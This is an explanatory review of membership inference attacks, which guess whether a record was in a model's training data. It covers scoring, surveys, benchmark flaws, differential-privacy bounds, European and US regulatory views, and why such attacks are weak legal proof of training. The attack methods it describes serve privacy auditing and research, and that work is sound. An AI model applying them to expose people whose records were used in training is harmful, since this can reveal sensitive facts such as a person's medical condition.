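# Membership inference as a measure of data leakage in large models

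## How a membership inference test works and how it is scored

A membership inference attack guesses from a machine-learning model's behavior whether a particular record, such as a patient's chart, a photograph, a shopping history or a web page, was in the model's training data. The answer alone can do harm. If every record in a training set came from a patient with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the set also learns that the person has HIV. An author might also want the answer because she suspects that a company trained on her book, and an engineer might need to know whether the questions in a public test for language models were in the training data.

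*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces membership inference to genomics, where Homer and colleagues used a database's published statistics to work out whether a given genome was in it. The attack was later applied to machine learning, and auditors now use its success rate to measure how much a model leaks about its training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) calls the attack the de facto standard for this purpose but argues that it overstates the risk.

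### The membership game

Researchers define success through a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. In the version that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use, it goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains a model on it. This is the target model.
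2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a random record from the training set, a member. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set, a non-member.
3. The attacker receives the record and some access to the model, but does not learn how the coin fell.
4. The attacker computes a score for the record and compares it with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the guess is "member".
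5. The attacker wins if the guess matches the coin.

The simplest score is the model's loss on the record, with the sign reversed. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the record, and training consists of pushing it down on the training data, so a low loss is a reason to suspect membership. For a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the loss on a text of n tokens is

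loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average surprise per token.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time, so Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of winning, minus one. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who never errs. They also show why any advantage must come from the model. If the training set is a random sample of the population, a random record from it has the same distribution as a record drawn directly from the population. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads given only the record is therefore still one half. An attacker who does better must be using something in the model that depends on which records it was trained on.

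The argument depends entirely on step 2, where both kinds of record come from one population. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that breaks this condition, in which someone puts the words "The quick, brown fox jumps" in front of every training document but not the non-members. An attacker who looks for the phrase gets nearly every answer right without querying the model, so the result does not measure leakage. Testers of a small classifier can easily avoid this problem by splitting one dataset in two before training. Testers of finished language models have often had to collect non-members afterwards, and many published test sets are faulty for that reason.

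On a sound test, a win rate above one half shows that the model carries information about its training records. A win rate of one half does not rule out such information, because the attacker may have used a poor score.

### What the attacker can see

Step 3 leaves open how much access the attacker gets, and results under different kinds of access are not comparable.

In the most restricted setting, the attacker sees only the model's predicted label, such as "cat", with no confidence score. The attacker then has to infer membership indirectly, for instance by altering the input and seeing how easily the label changes. More often the attacker gets probabilities, one for each class from a classifier or one for each token of the text from a language model. The attacker can get token probabilities from an API that returns them or by running a model whose weights are public. Researchers call both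 label-only and probability access black-box access. Under white-box access, as *LeakBoost* (2026) defines it, the attacker also has the model's parameters, internal activations and gradients (how the loss responds to small changes). White-box attacks usually find a stronger signal, but few outsiders have that access to a commercial model.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the data. Wu and Cao use "grey-box" for an attacker who can query the model and also holds part of the training data or knows its structure. Their white-box attacker holds the whole training set and, as they concede, has nothing left to infer. An attacker with similar data and enough computing power can train reference models, which are built like the target but on known data, and compare the target with them. The best-known attack of this sort is LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack. A reference-free attack uses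 only the target's outputs.

### Overfitting and the first attacks

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought the attack to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They attacked classifiers trained by Google's and Amazon's cloud services, with only black-box access and without knowing what kind of model the services used. They had the same service train a set of "shadow models" (the original name for reference models) on data they controlled, and recorded these models' outputs on records inside and outside each training set. They then trained a second classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart and applied it to the target model's outputs. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

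The signal came largely from overfitting. A model overfits when it does better on its training records than on new records from the same population. One of the Google models, trained on people's location histories, classified every training record correctly but only 66% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever that model's answer is right flags all of the members and 66% of the non-members, an advantage of 0.34. Yeom and colleagues proved that if the loss can never exceed some bound B, an attacker who guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B has an advantage of exactly the generalisation error (average loss on new records minus average loss on training records) divided by B. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for an attack to work, but it is not necessary. They also constructed a training procedure that plants a secret response in the model for each training record. The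 model generalised about as well as an ordinary one, but an attacker who held the keys could identify members almost perfectly. That procedure leaks membership by design, but an ordinary model with a small generalisation error can also behave very differently on a few unusual records than on the rest.

### Scoring an attack

An attack's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members it correctly flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. The attacker's advantage in the game is TPR minus FPR. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR for every possible threshold, and it equals the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

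Early papers mostly reported the AUC or the accuracy on a test set split evenly between members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues showed that such averages can mislead badly. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, half of the CIFAR-10 training set, with the usual precautions against overfitting, and ran the loss attack on it. The attack was 60% accurate overall. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should be the most likely members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack could reliably identify some non-members but not members. With the threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%, it detected no members at all.

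They also object in principle to averaging accuracy over all users. One attack might identify a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guess at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first has exposed anyone.

There is another reason to care about false positives, and it has to do with how rare members are. The game uses a fair coin, so half the records under test are members. Outside the game the share of members among the records that someone might test, the base rate p, can be anything. What a person holding a flagged record wants to know is the precision, the share of flagged records that really are members:

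precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Take an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%. Among 1,000 records of which half are members, it flags 50 members and 5 non-members, so precision is 91%. Now take 10,000 records of which 1% are members. The attack flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, and precision is about 9%. Neither the attack nor the model has changed. Cutting the FPR by a factor of ten, with the same TPR, repairs most of the damage:

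| Share of members among the records tested | Precision at TPR 10%, FPR 1% | Precision at TPR 10%, FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

At a base rate of p, the odds that a flagged record is a member are (TPR/FPR) × p/(1 − p). Jebreel and colleagues argue that members are normally a small minority of the relevant population, and ask for 95% precision at a base rate of 10%. The odds must therefore rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR. No attack can do this at an FPR of 1%, because the TPR would have to exceed 100%. Their 10% is a judgement about classifiers. For language models, the right base rate varies enormously with the record, since a famous Wikipedia article is very probably in any large web corpus and a private letter very probably is not.

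Because the base rate is often unknown, Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, and let readers supply their own base rate. Most researchers now report this along with the AUC, which uses every record in the test and can detect a weak overall tendency that a count of confident hits would miss. The two numbers can look very different. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used coin flips to choose which documents to insert into an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with one billion parameters, and compared the result with a twin model trained without them. The comparison gave an AUC of 0.767, which looks respectable, but it caught 3.8% of the members at an FPR of 1%. By the formula above, the precision is 79% if half the tested documents are members, and about 4% if one in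 a hundred is.

### How language model training differs

Developers train large language models in stages. Pre-training takes most of the computation. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training continues this on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant, typically through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's attempts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pre-training, 100 billion in mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion so that the models can handle long documents. These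 numbers keep growing, and most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open release from November, had 15 to 22 trillion tokens of pre-training, while the largest had about 1.9 trillion of mid-training.

Pre-training has traditionally used most text once, which is still a fair description for the bulk of a web corpus but not for its best parts. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a single pass as the norm before 2024. It reports that developers now reuse scarce high-quality data, and that Olmo 3 caps repetition at four to seven passes for any one domain. The larger model in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) was trained for four passes over the same 570 billion tokens of selected web text.

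The first attacks targeted classifiers trained on far less data, and for many more passes, than today's language models. Shokri and colleagues trained their own network for the shopping data on 10,000 records, for up to 200 passes. Each record was one ten-thousandth of the data, whereas a web page of 1,000 tokens is about one part in six billion of Olmo 3's pre-training run. In a single pass, every page is also new to the model, so the gap between training loss and loss on unseen text, which the early attacks relied on, has little chance to grow. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that findings from strong attacks in simplified settings do not carry over to today's language models. To isolate the effect of repetition, they trained a model of 44 million parameters for one pass over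 a full dataset, then trained the same architecture for two passes over half of it, which kept the total number of tokens the same. LiRA's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

Modern training data also makes membership harder to define. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers drew on Nemotron-CC, a public collection of web text. About three quarters of the tokens they kept from it are rephrasings, translations and question-and-answer pairs that the collection's makers generated from web pages. If membership means word-for-word inclusion, a page that was included only as a paraphrase is a non-member. When an attack flags such a page as a member, the tester counts a false positive, even though the model was trained on the page's content.

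## What the surveys cover and what they leave out

K2-Horizon's training data contains paraphrased web pages, and the surveys differ on whether the original pages count as members. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack for "an exact input", so a page is not a member if only a paraphrase of it was in the training data. *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2026) calls a text x exposed if the pre-training corpus contains some text x′ with b(x, x′) = 1, where b is a function that decides whether two texts match. This is the same definition if b requires identical strings, but the original pages are members if b accepts close rewordings. The 2026 survey leaves the choice of b open and lists paraphrased text among the cases that existing methods detect poorly.

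Wu and Cao extend the word "member" further by also covering attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents in a database and adds them to the prompt. The attacker wants to know whether a given document is in that database, and the simplest attack is to ask the model whether the document appears in its context. A successful attack reveals what the database holds, but not what the model retained from training.

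The three surveys differ in most other respects too:

| | Hu and colleagues | Wu and Cao | Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2021 (journal version 2022) | 2025 | 2025 (preprint 2026) |
| Scope | Attacks and defenses | Attacks at each stage, from pre-training to retrieval | Membership inference and test contamination, with countermeasures |
| Models | Classifiers, generative, embedding and regression models | Language and multimodal models | English, text-only language models |
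| Works covered | Over 100 papers | 25 attack studies in the overview tables | Nine methods compared side by side |
| How they sort the work | Target model, attacker's knowledge, method, training algorithm, task domain | Access, use of a reference model, stage of training | Application scenario and type of user |
| Ran attacks themselves | No | No | No |
| Open problems named | Theory of why attacks work; attacks under other levels of access; a good shared benchmark | Attacks without a preset threshold; realistic test data; telling fine-tuning members from pre-training members; comparison across architectures | Paraphrased, partial and rare text; unlearning; detection by meaning |

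In 2024, Niu and colleagues published a 51-page survey in the *Journal of Information and Intelligence* that again covers attacks on machine-learning models in general and defenses against them. The date of the newest survey in the table is slightly misleading, because Tong and colleagues published it in conference proceedings in 2025 and the preprint followed in May 2026.

### How the surveys sort attacks

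The surveys by Hu and colleagues and by Wu and Cao both begin with what the attacker can see, the most settled part of the taxonomy. Hu and colleagues include a level between seeing only the label and seeing all the probabilities, where the attacker gets the probabilities of only the few most likely classes. They consider label-only attacks the most dangerous when they work, because almost anyone who can use the model can carry them out.

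The surveys then divide attacks by method. In a classifier-based attack, the attacker trains a second model to recognize members, as Shokri and colleagues did with their shadow models. In a metric-based attack, the attacker computes one number from the target's output and compares it with a threshold. The number may be the loss, the highest class probability, whether the prediction is right, or the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when one class gets most of the probability.

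Entropy has a defect that a later variant repairs. Suppose a classifier looks at a picture of a dog and gives "cat" a probability of 1. The entropy is 0, so the attack flags the picture as a member, although a confident mistake is good evidence that the model never trained on it. The modified version takes the correct label y into account:

−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ log(1 − pᵢ)

This is 0 for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong one.

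Wu and Cao instead divide methods by whether the attacker needs a reference model. Shokri and colleagues' attack uses both a reference model and a trained classifier, which makes the two divisions look alike, but many attacks use only one. One attack in Wu and Cao's survey needs no reference model and trains a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on the target's token probabilities for documents of known membership. LiRA, which came out after Hu and colleagues had finished collecting papers, trains many reference models and applies a threshold to a likelihood ratio instead of training a classifier. Wu and Cao also use "likelihood ratio" for a simpler test, in which the attacker divides the probability that the target gives a text by the probability that a single reference model gives it.

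Some attacks do not fit into a single category. Dataset inference, which decides whether a whole collection was in the training data, combines several scores, one of which compares the target with a reference model. Wu and Cao describe it among the reference-model attacks but list it in their overview table as an attack on the target alone. Either classification is defensible, but the choice affects how many attacks of each type a reader would count in such a table.

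Tong and colleagues organize their survey by who is affected: developers whose test questions have leaked into the training data, people whose personal data web crawlers have collected, copyright holders, and owners of source code. This grouping is less useful for understanding how an attack works, but it brings out difficulties specific to one kind of data. Much source code, for example, follows fixed patterns, so a language model can easily predict a standard function whether or not the file containing it was in the training data. Tong and colleagues report a high false-positive rate for code, so a threshold chosen on news articles would not be safe to use there.

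### From classifiers to language models

Most of the attacks that Hu and colleagues review target classifiers, usually trained on shopping and hospital records, location histories, census data or small images. Their explanation of why the attacks work also fits such models, since it relies on finite training sets, networks with room to memorize them, and "tens to hundreds" of training passes over the same records. Hu and colleagues treat overfitting as the main cause but report exceptions, above all work by Long and colleagues, who identified particular vulnerable records in classifiers whose training and test accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. They describe rigorous theory of why the attacks work as still in its infancy.

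In its coverage of generative models, the 2021 survey by Hu and colleagues mostly discusses generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Hu and colleagues consider these harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker gets images from the generator but no score for the record in question. Language models are also generative, but they give a probability to any text the attacker submits, so the old loss attack can be applied almost unchanged. However, Wu and Cao warn that loss-based attacks can have high false-positive rates on large, well-trained models, which also predict unseen text well.

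By 2025, research had settled on a narrow set of targets. Of the 11 attacks on pre-training data in Wu and Cao's overview, eight were tested on Pythia, an open family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, so much of the evidence comes from one family of models. Pythia suits these tests because its training data are public, which lets testers know which texts are members.

There is less work on multimodal models. Seven of the 25 studies attack them. Six target models that combine images and text, and one targets a system that recognizes emotions. The loss attack does not transfer directly, because many multimodal models never have to predict an image as tokens. One attack instead asks the model to describe the image, feeds the description back in, and measures how uncertain the model is about the words. Wu and Cao found almost no work on multimodal models at stages other than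 pre-training and fine-tuning.

### Why a survey cannot rank attacks

The surveys do not show which attack is best. Wu and Cao's overview tables list each attack's target, dataset, access and year, but not its success rate. Tong and colleagues compare nine methods by whether the code, the data and a benchmark are available, and five have all three. They also call one attack on copyrighted text state-of-the-art without giving a figure for it.

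The restraint in the tables is sensible, as a theorem that Hu and colleagues reproduce from Bentley and colleagues makes clear. Let p₀ be a classifier's accuracy on its training records, p₁ its accuracy on new records, and q the share of members among all the records in question. Then there is an attack whose success rate is at least

max{q, 1 − q, q·p₀ + (1 − q)(1 − p₁)}.

The first two terms are the success rates of always answering "member" and always answering "non-member". The third is the success rate of answering "member" whenever the classifier is right. Google's location model classified all of its training records and 66% of new ones correctly. If half the records are members, the third attack succeeds 67% of the time. If one in a hundred is a member, it succeeds 35% of the time, and always answering "non-member" succeeds 99% of the time. A table that listed the 67% from one paper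 beside the 35% from another would make the same attack on the same model look like two attacks of very different strength.

The base rate is only one reason that published results are hard to compare. The papers that Hu and colleagues tabulate also report different metrics (attack success rate in some, AUC or F1-score in others) on different datasets and targets, and no formula converts one result into another. Comparing the attacks requires running them all on the same target, with the same members and non-members, and scoring them in the same way.

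Hu and colleagues collected datasets and metrics partly so that others could build a common benchmark. Niu and colleagues built one for classifiers, called MIBench, and re-ran many published attacks on it in *SoK* (2023). A ranking from such a benchmark is far more useful than one assembled from separate papers. But it holds only for classifiers trained on modest amounts of data, and the findings of Hayes and colleagues give good reason not to extend it to models trained on trillions of tokens.

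### Four language-model studies in one table

Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, a position paper, want a common benchmark for language models. They reviewed 107 publications, kept 50, and compared four in detail. Their description of the four, taken from two of their tables, comes to this:

| Study | Attack | Test split | AUC |
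|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Black-box, from perplexity (the exponential of the loss) | Post-hoc | None given |
| Puerto and colleagues | Black-box with reference models | Mixed, post-hoc | About 0.7 |
| Hayes and colleagues | White-box with reference models | Post-hoc | Below 0.7 |
| Duan and colleagues | Black-box | Controlled | About 0.5 |

The last column is not a reliable ranking of the attacks, although it would put Puerto and colleagues' attack at the top. Baidoo and Diboo warn against comparing results across architectures, and the entries give reasons for a broader warning.

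Wu and Cao also cover the study by Puerto and colleagues. They describe an attack that uses the target model's own scores and a classifier trained on known members and non-members, and they put it among the grey-box attacks that need no reference model. Their description conflicts with the other one on both access and method, and theirs is more convincing because they explain the procedure. They add that Puerto and colleagues tested everything from single sentences to whole collections of documents and found larger units easier to identify, so an AUC of 0.7 means little without the size of the unit.

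More seriously, the entry for Hayes and colleagues wrongly labels their split post-hoc. Baidoo and Diboo define a post-hoc split as one whose members and non-members the tester assembles after training, and they rightly warn that such a split can inflate an attack's score. But Hayes and colleagues trained their own target models and attacked them with LiRA, which compares models trained with and without a given record, so they had to decide before training which records each model would see. The "white-box" label is also doubtful, since LiRA needs only the target model's score for a record, not its parameters.

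The mistake affects the argument because Baidoo and Diboo cite three of the four studies as evidence that post-hoc sampling has inflated the reported metrics, and without the study by Hayes and colleagues they have two. They also list that study twice in their bibliography, under its preprint title and under its conference title, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

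In their experiment on repeated passes, Hayes and colleagues kept the attack and the architecture the same, but the AUC changed by more than the difference between some of the rows. So even with a correct label, "below 0.7" would not be a property of the attack.

Much of Baidoo and Diboo's advice is still sound. They ask testers to report the TPR at an FPR of 1% or less, draw members and non-members from the same period, report pre-training and fine-tuning results separately, and publish failures. They also say that an attack with an AUC of 0.7 and a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1% might be useless in practice. That depends on the share of tested records that are members. Precision would be about 95% if half were members and about 17% if one in a hundred were.

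The proposed replacement, HALOB-MIA, is less persuasive. The tester computes five features for each record, fits a logistic regression that predicts membership from them, and scales the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. Each record then gets a score between 0 and 1 from the weighted features, and the benchmark result is the average score over the entire test set.

That average includes members and non-members alike, so it cannot measure how well the attack separates them. If half the records are members, an attack that gives every member 0.9 and every non-member 0.1 averages 0.5, and so does an attack that gives every record 0.5. Taking absolute values also means that a feature that is lower for members, such as the loss, would push the score in the wrong direction unless the tester had already reversed its sign. Baidoo and Diboo report no experiments with the method, and the weights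 in their worked example add up to 1.10 instead of 1. The method also would not fix the problem that worries them most, because on a post-hoc split the regression would learn whatever separates the two sets, including differences in date or style that have nothing to do with training.

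## Three views of what a membership result says about leakage

Even if a tester avoids all of these mistakes and reports a sound result, such as a TPR of 4% at an FPR of 1%, researchers will disagree about what it means. Many treat membership as the basic measure of what a model reveals about its training records, and official bodies in Europe and the United States list membership inference as a risk to confidentiality. Others argue that nobody has shown the attacks to work well on large language models, and that even a better attack could not prove what a company trained on. A third group accepts many of the published results on classifiers but thinks they exaggerate the harm to real people.

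### Membership as the basic measure

The theoretical case comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that developers obtain by limiting each record's influence on the model during training and adding random noise. A randomized training procedure M has this guarantee, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

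A small ε means that the model would come out much the same with or without the record, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Now let D contain Ann's record, let D′ be the same data without it, and let S be the set of all models for which a given attacker would call Ann's record a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR and the one on the right is its FPR, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

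At ε = 1, δ = 0 and an FPR of 1%, the TPR is at most 2.7%. The derivation assumes nothing about how the attacker reaches an answer, so the limit holds even for an attacker with the model's weights, unlimited computing power and a method nobody has invented yet. An experiment cannot give that assurance, because it covers only the attacks the tester ran.

The inequality also limits how confident an attacker can become that a record is in the data. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is at most e^ε when δ = 0. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts by giving Ann's record a 1% chance of being in the data can raise that to at most 2.7%, and one who starts at 50% can reach at most 73%. If ε is below about 5.1, no attack can reach the 171-fold ratio that Jebreel and colleagues require.

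Developers often accept a much larger ε because noise makes a model less accurate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of the 2020 US census, which published its statistics with an ε of 19.61. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, an attack could find every member with about three false alarms per billion non-members and still satisfy the inequality. The real leakage may be far smaller, because the mathematical analysis often assumes the worst case, so NIST recommends measuring it with attacks as well.

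An attack with a given TPR and FPR shows that ε is at least ln((TPR − δ)/FPR). Jebreel and colleagues list a LiRA result on CIFAR-10 with a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001%. Taken at face value and with δ = 0, this result implies that ε is at least about 7.7 for that training procedure. A large part of the appeal of membership as a measure is that it puts the upper limit on leakage from theory and the lower limit from attacks on the same scale.

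Membership inference also covers more specific leaks, such as the extraction of training records. Suppose an attacker can get a model to print a patient's record if it was in the training data, but almost never otherwise. Checking whether the model prints the record is then a membership test with a high TPR and a low FPR. A training procedure that keeps every membership test weak therefore also keeps the extraction of individual records rare. However, a successful membership test does not imply extraction, because the attacker usually needs the record to run the test and may learn only that it was in the data.

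Membership also does not cover every kind of leak. In property inference, the attacker estimates something about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. NIST notes that several studies tried differential privacy against such attacks and reported negative results. Membership is therefore at best a basic measure of leakage about individual records.

### Official bodies on membership as a harm

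The other argument for the measure is that membership can be sensitive in itself. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives a less obvious example in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*. A model trained on hospital records predicts when patients will go home. An attacker who establishes that someone's record was in the training data learns that the person visited one of those hospitals during a certain period, even without learning anything from the record itself.

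The ICO judges the risk by how revealing membership is. It considers the risk lower for a model trained on a large number of people from the general population, and potentially serious for one trained on patients with dementia. Its audit material, *Information security and integrity*, lists measures against membership inference among the controls the ICO expects organizations to have.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's data protection regulators, ties membership to a legal question. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, in which case EU data protection law would not apply to the model itself. The EDPB answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training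 set, or obtain it through queries, must be insignificant. This must hold for every person in the data and for all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

The EDPB gives membership inference as an example of what an attacker may be able to do in realistic scenarios, and lists it among the attacks that developers could test against. It warns that passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The EDPB's opinion sets no numerical threshold, so a developer who measures a true positive rate of 4% at a false positive rate of 1% cannot tell from it whether the model passes.

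The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are a draft, open for public comment until October 30 according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB proposes that data are safely anonymous if no one can isolate a person's record, link it to other data, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about the person. To check for such inferences, an assessor can compare two versions of the data, one produced with the person's records and one without. If the inference works only on the first version, the data relate to that person. Differential privacy is defined by the same comparison, between D and D′, but here the result has legal consequences. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* reports that, under the draft, membership inference can violate the last criterion even if the attacker learns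 nothing else. A violation calls for further analysis of whether the data still count as anonymous.

### Why a membership attack is weak proof

An author who sues an AI company over her book has to convince a court that the company trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership attacks cannot prove this for commercial models.

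The case against the attacks rests partly on experiments. For instance, when Duan and colleagues drew members and non-members from the same source, attacks on language models barely beat guessing. That part of the case has weakened since 2024. Hayes and colleagues got LiRA clearly above chance on language models they trained themselves, and Banaei and colleagues beat chance with a twin model, though they identified few members with confidence. However, the main argument of Zhang and colleagues does not depend on how strong the attack is.

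An accuser has to show that her test would rarely accuse a developer who had left the document out. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who has collected a data set that includes document x and then flips a coin. Depending on how it falls, the developer keeps x or removes it, and then trains the model. The null hypothesis is that the model f comes from D₀, the data without x. The accuser rejects this hypothesis if some score T(f, x), such as the loss, falls in a chosen range S. The false-positive rate is then

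FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained on D₀.

Here the document is fixed, and the probability is over repeated training runs. To estimate it, the accuser would have to train many models on all the training data except x, but she does not know the rest of the data, the training procedure is usually secret, and each run of a large model is extremely expensive.

Researchers commonly estimate the false positive rate (FPR) as the share of other known non-members that the attack flags in the one model they have. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that this estimate can differ greatly from the chance that the attack flags a document x when the model was trained without it. Suppose that a model trained without x has a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 the other half, while its loss on every other outside document is always 1. The accuser claims that x was in the data whenever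 the loss is below 0.5. The attack flags none of the other documents, so the estimated FPR is 0, but a developer who never used x has a 50% chance of being falsely accused.

Suitable non-members are also hard to find. Articles from after the model's cutoff date can serve as non-members, but they mention later events, which is the usual weakness of a post-hoc split. A tester can instead compare documents from just before and just after the cutoff, but the result then applies only to documents from around that date. The earlier documents may not be members either, because a developer with a February cutoff may have last collected data from the relevant site a year before.

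Another approach compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Final versions tend to be better than drafts, which might be enough to give them a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show a deeper problem. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because publication filled the web with text about Harry Potter. For a fair comparison, the accuser would have to replace every trace of the book on the web and then retrain the model. The same problem undermines the evidence of authors suing OpenAI, who pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books. A model trained only on the books' Wikipedia pages might do the same.

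### Three forms of proof that avoid the problem

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The simplest is a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a document before publishing it, for instance in the page's HTML code. The owner draws the string from a set X of equally likely candidates and later ranks all the candidates by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the string, the ranking doesn't depend on which candidate the owner drew, so the real one ranks in the top k with probability at most k/|X|. If the string is a random nine-digit number, there are a billion candidates, and a test that requires the real one to rank in the top 1,000 has an FPR of at most one in a million.

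This bound requires no retraining. It averages over the random choice of string, so a single string on which the model behaves oddly hardly affects it. The essential requirement is therefore random selection, which a coin-flip experiment on an open model also provides.

A watermark spreads the random choice across a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the owner generates the text with a language model that slightly favors green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up some of the preference. In one illustration, a passage has 28 green tokens where about 9 would be expected by chance, and the probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Detection can work even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

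The remaining kind of evidence is extraction, in which the accuser shows that the model reproduces a long passage of her text. Zhang and colleagues estimate the FPR as roughly |P|/|U|, where P is the set of prompts she tried and U is the set of plausible continuations. If she tried a million prompts and the passage has 50 tokens, each with two equally plausible options, U has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) members and the FPR is about one in a billion. The estimate assumes that all continuations are about equally likely beforehand. It fails for a prompt like "1 2 3 4", which a model can continue with "5 6 7 8" without having seen her text. A widely quoted passage is also weaker evidence that the model trained on her copy, because it may have learned the passage from a quotation on another site.

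These remedies leave many authors without a test. Nobody can add a canary to a novel already in print. Developers who strip hidden text or train on paraphrases, as some now do for web pages, may unintentionally remove canaries. Novelists are unlikely to let a language model reword their books to add a watermark. Extraction works only on text the model has memorized well, so a failed extraction does not show that a text was absent from the training data.

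### How far the argument reaches

Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to the use of membership tests as proof about large commercial models. They consider the tests sound in the laboratory, where researchers can train models with and without a record, and in audits of differential privacy. They also see a use for them in extraction, where an attacker generates many texts and uses a membership score to choose which to check. There the false positive rate only has to be low enough to reduce the amount of checking.

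The argument also concerns an accuser's burden of proof, whereas the EDPB's opinion places the burden on the developer. If a regulator cannot confirm that a developer took effective steps to make a model anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has failed to meet its legal obligations. Unlike an outside author, the developer has the data and the training code, and could in principle train the missing comparison models, although the cost may be prohibitive. A developer therefore cannot answer a regulator by pointing out that outsiders cannot bound their false-positive rate. An author who sues may need a different kind of evidence from the same model.

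### Whether the measure exaggerates harm

Jebreel and colleagues focus on how an attack affects a person in the training data. They count a membership attack as a real privacy threat only if it meets all five of their conditions, which they apply to 13 influential attacks on classifiers in 61 combinations of attack and data set.

| Condition | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to disclose something sensitive | Data cover an entire population; no two records match what the attacker knows but differ in the secret value; attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No data set covered its population |
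| No overfitting | Training accuracy at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Competitive model | Test accuracy at most 5% below the best published | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
| Reliable inference | Precision of at least 95% when 10% of the records are members, with an FPR near zero | 16 of 61 combinations |
| Feasible cost | Low or moderate: at most one extra model, a simple decision rule and few queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

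No attack met the last four conditions together. Shokri and colleagues reported 97% precision on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, but the model they attacked classified only 20% of new pictures correctly, while the best models reached 96%. The precision falls to 78% if 10% of the tested pictures are members. Researchers also often set aside half their data for reference models, which leaves the target model with less data and makes it overfit more. These are fair criticisms of headline results from classifiers.

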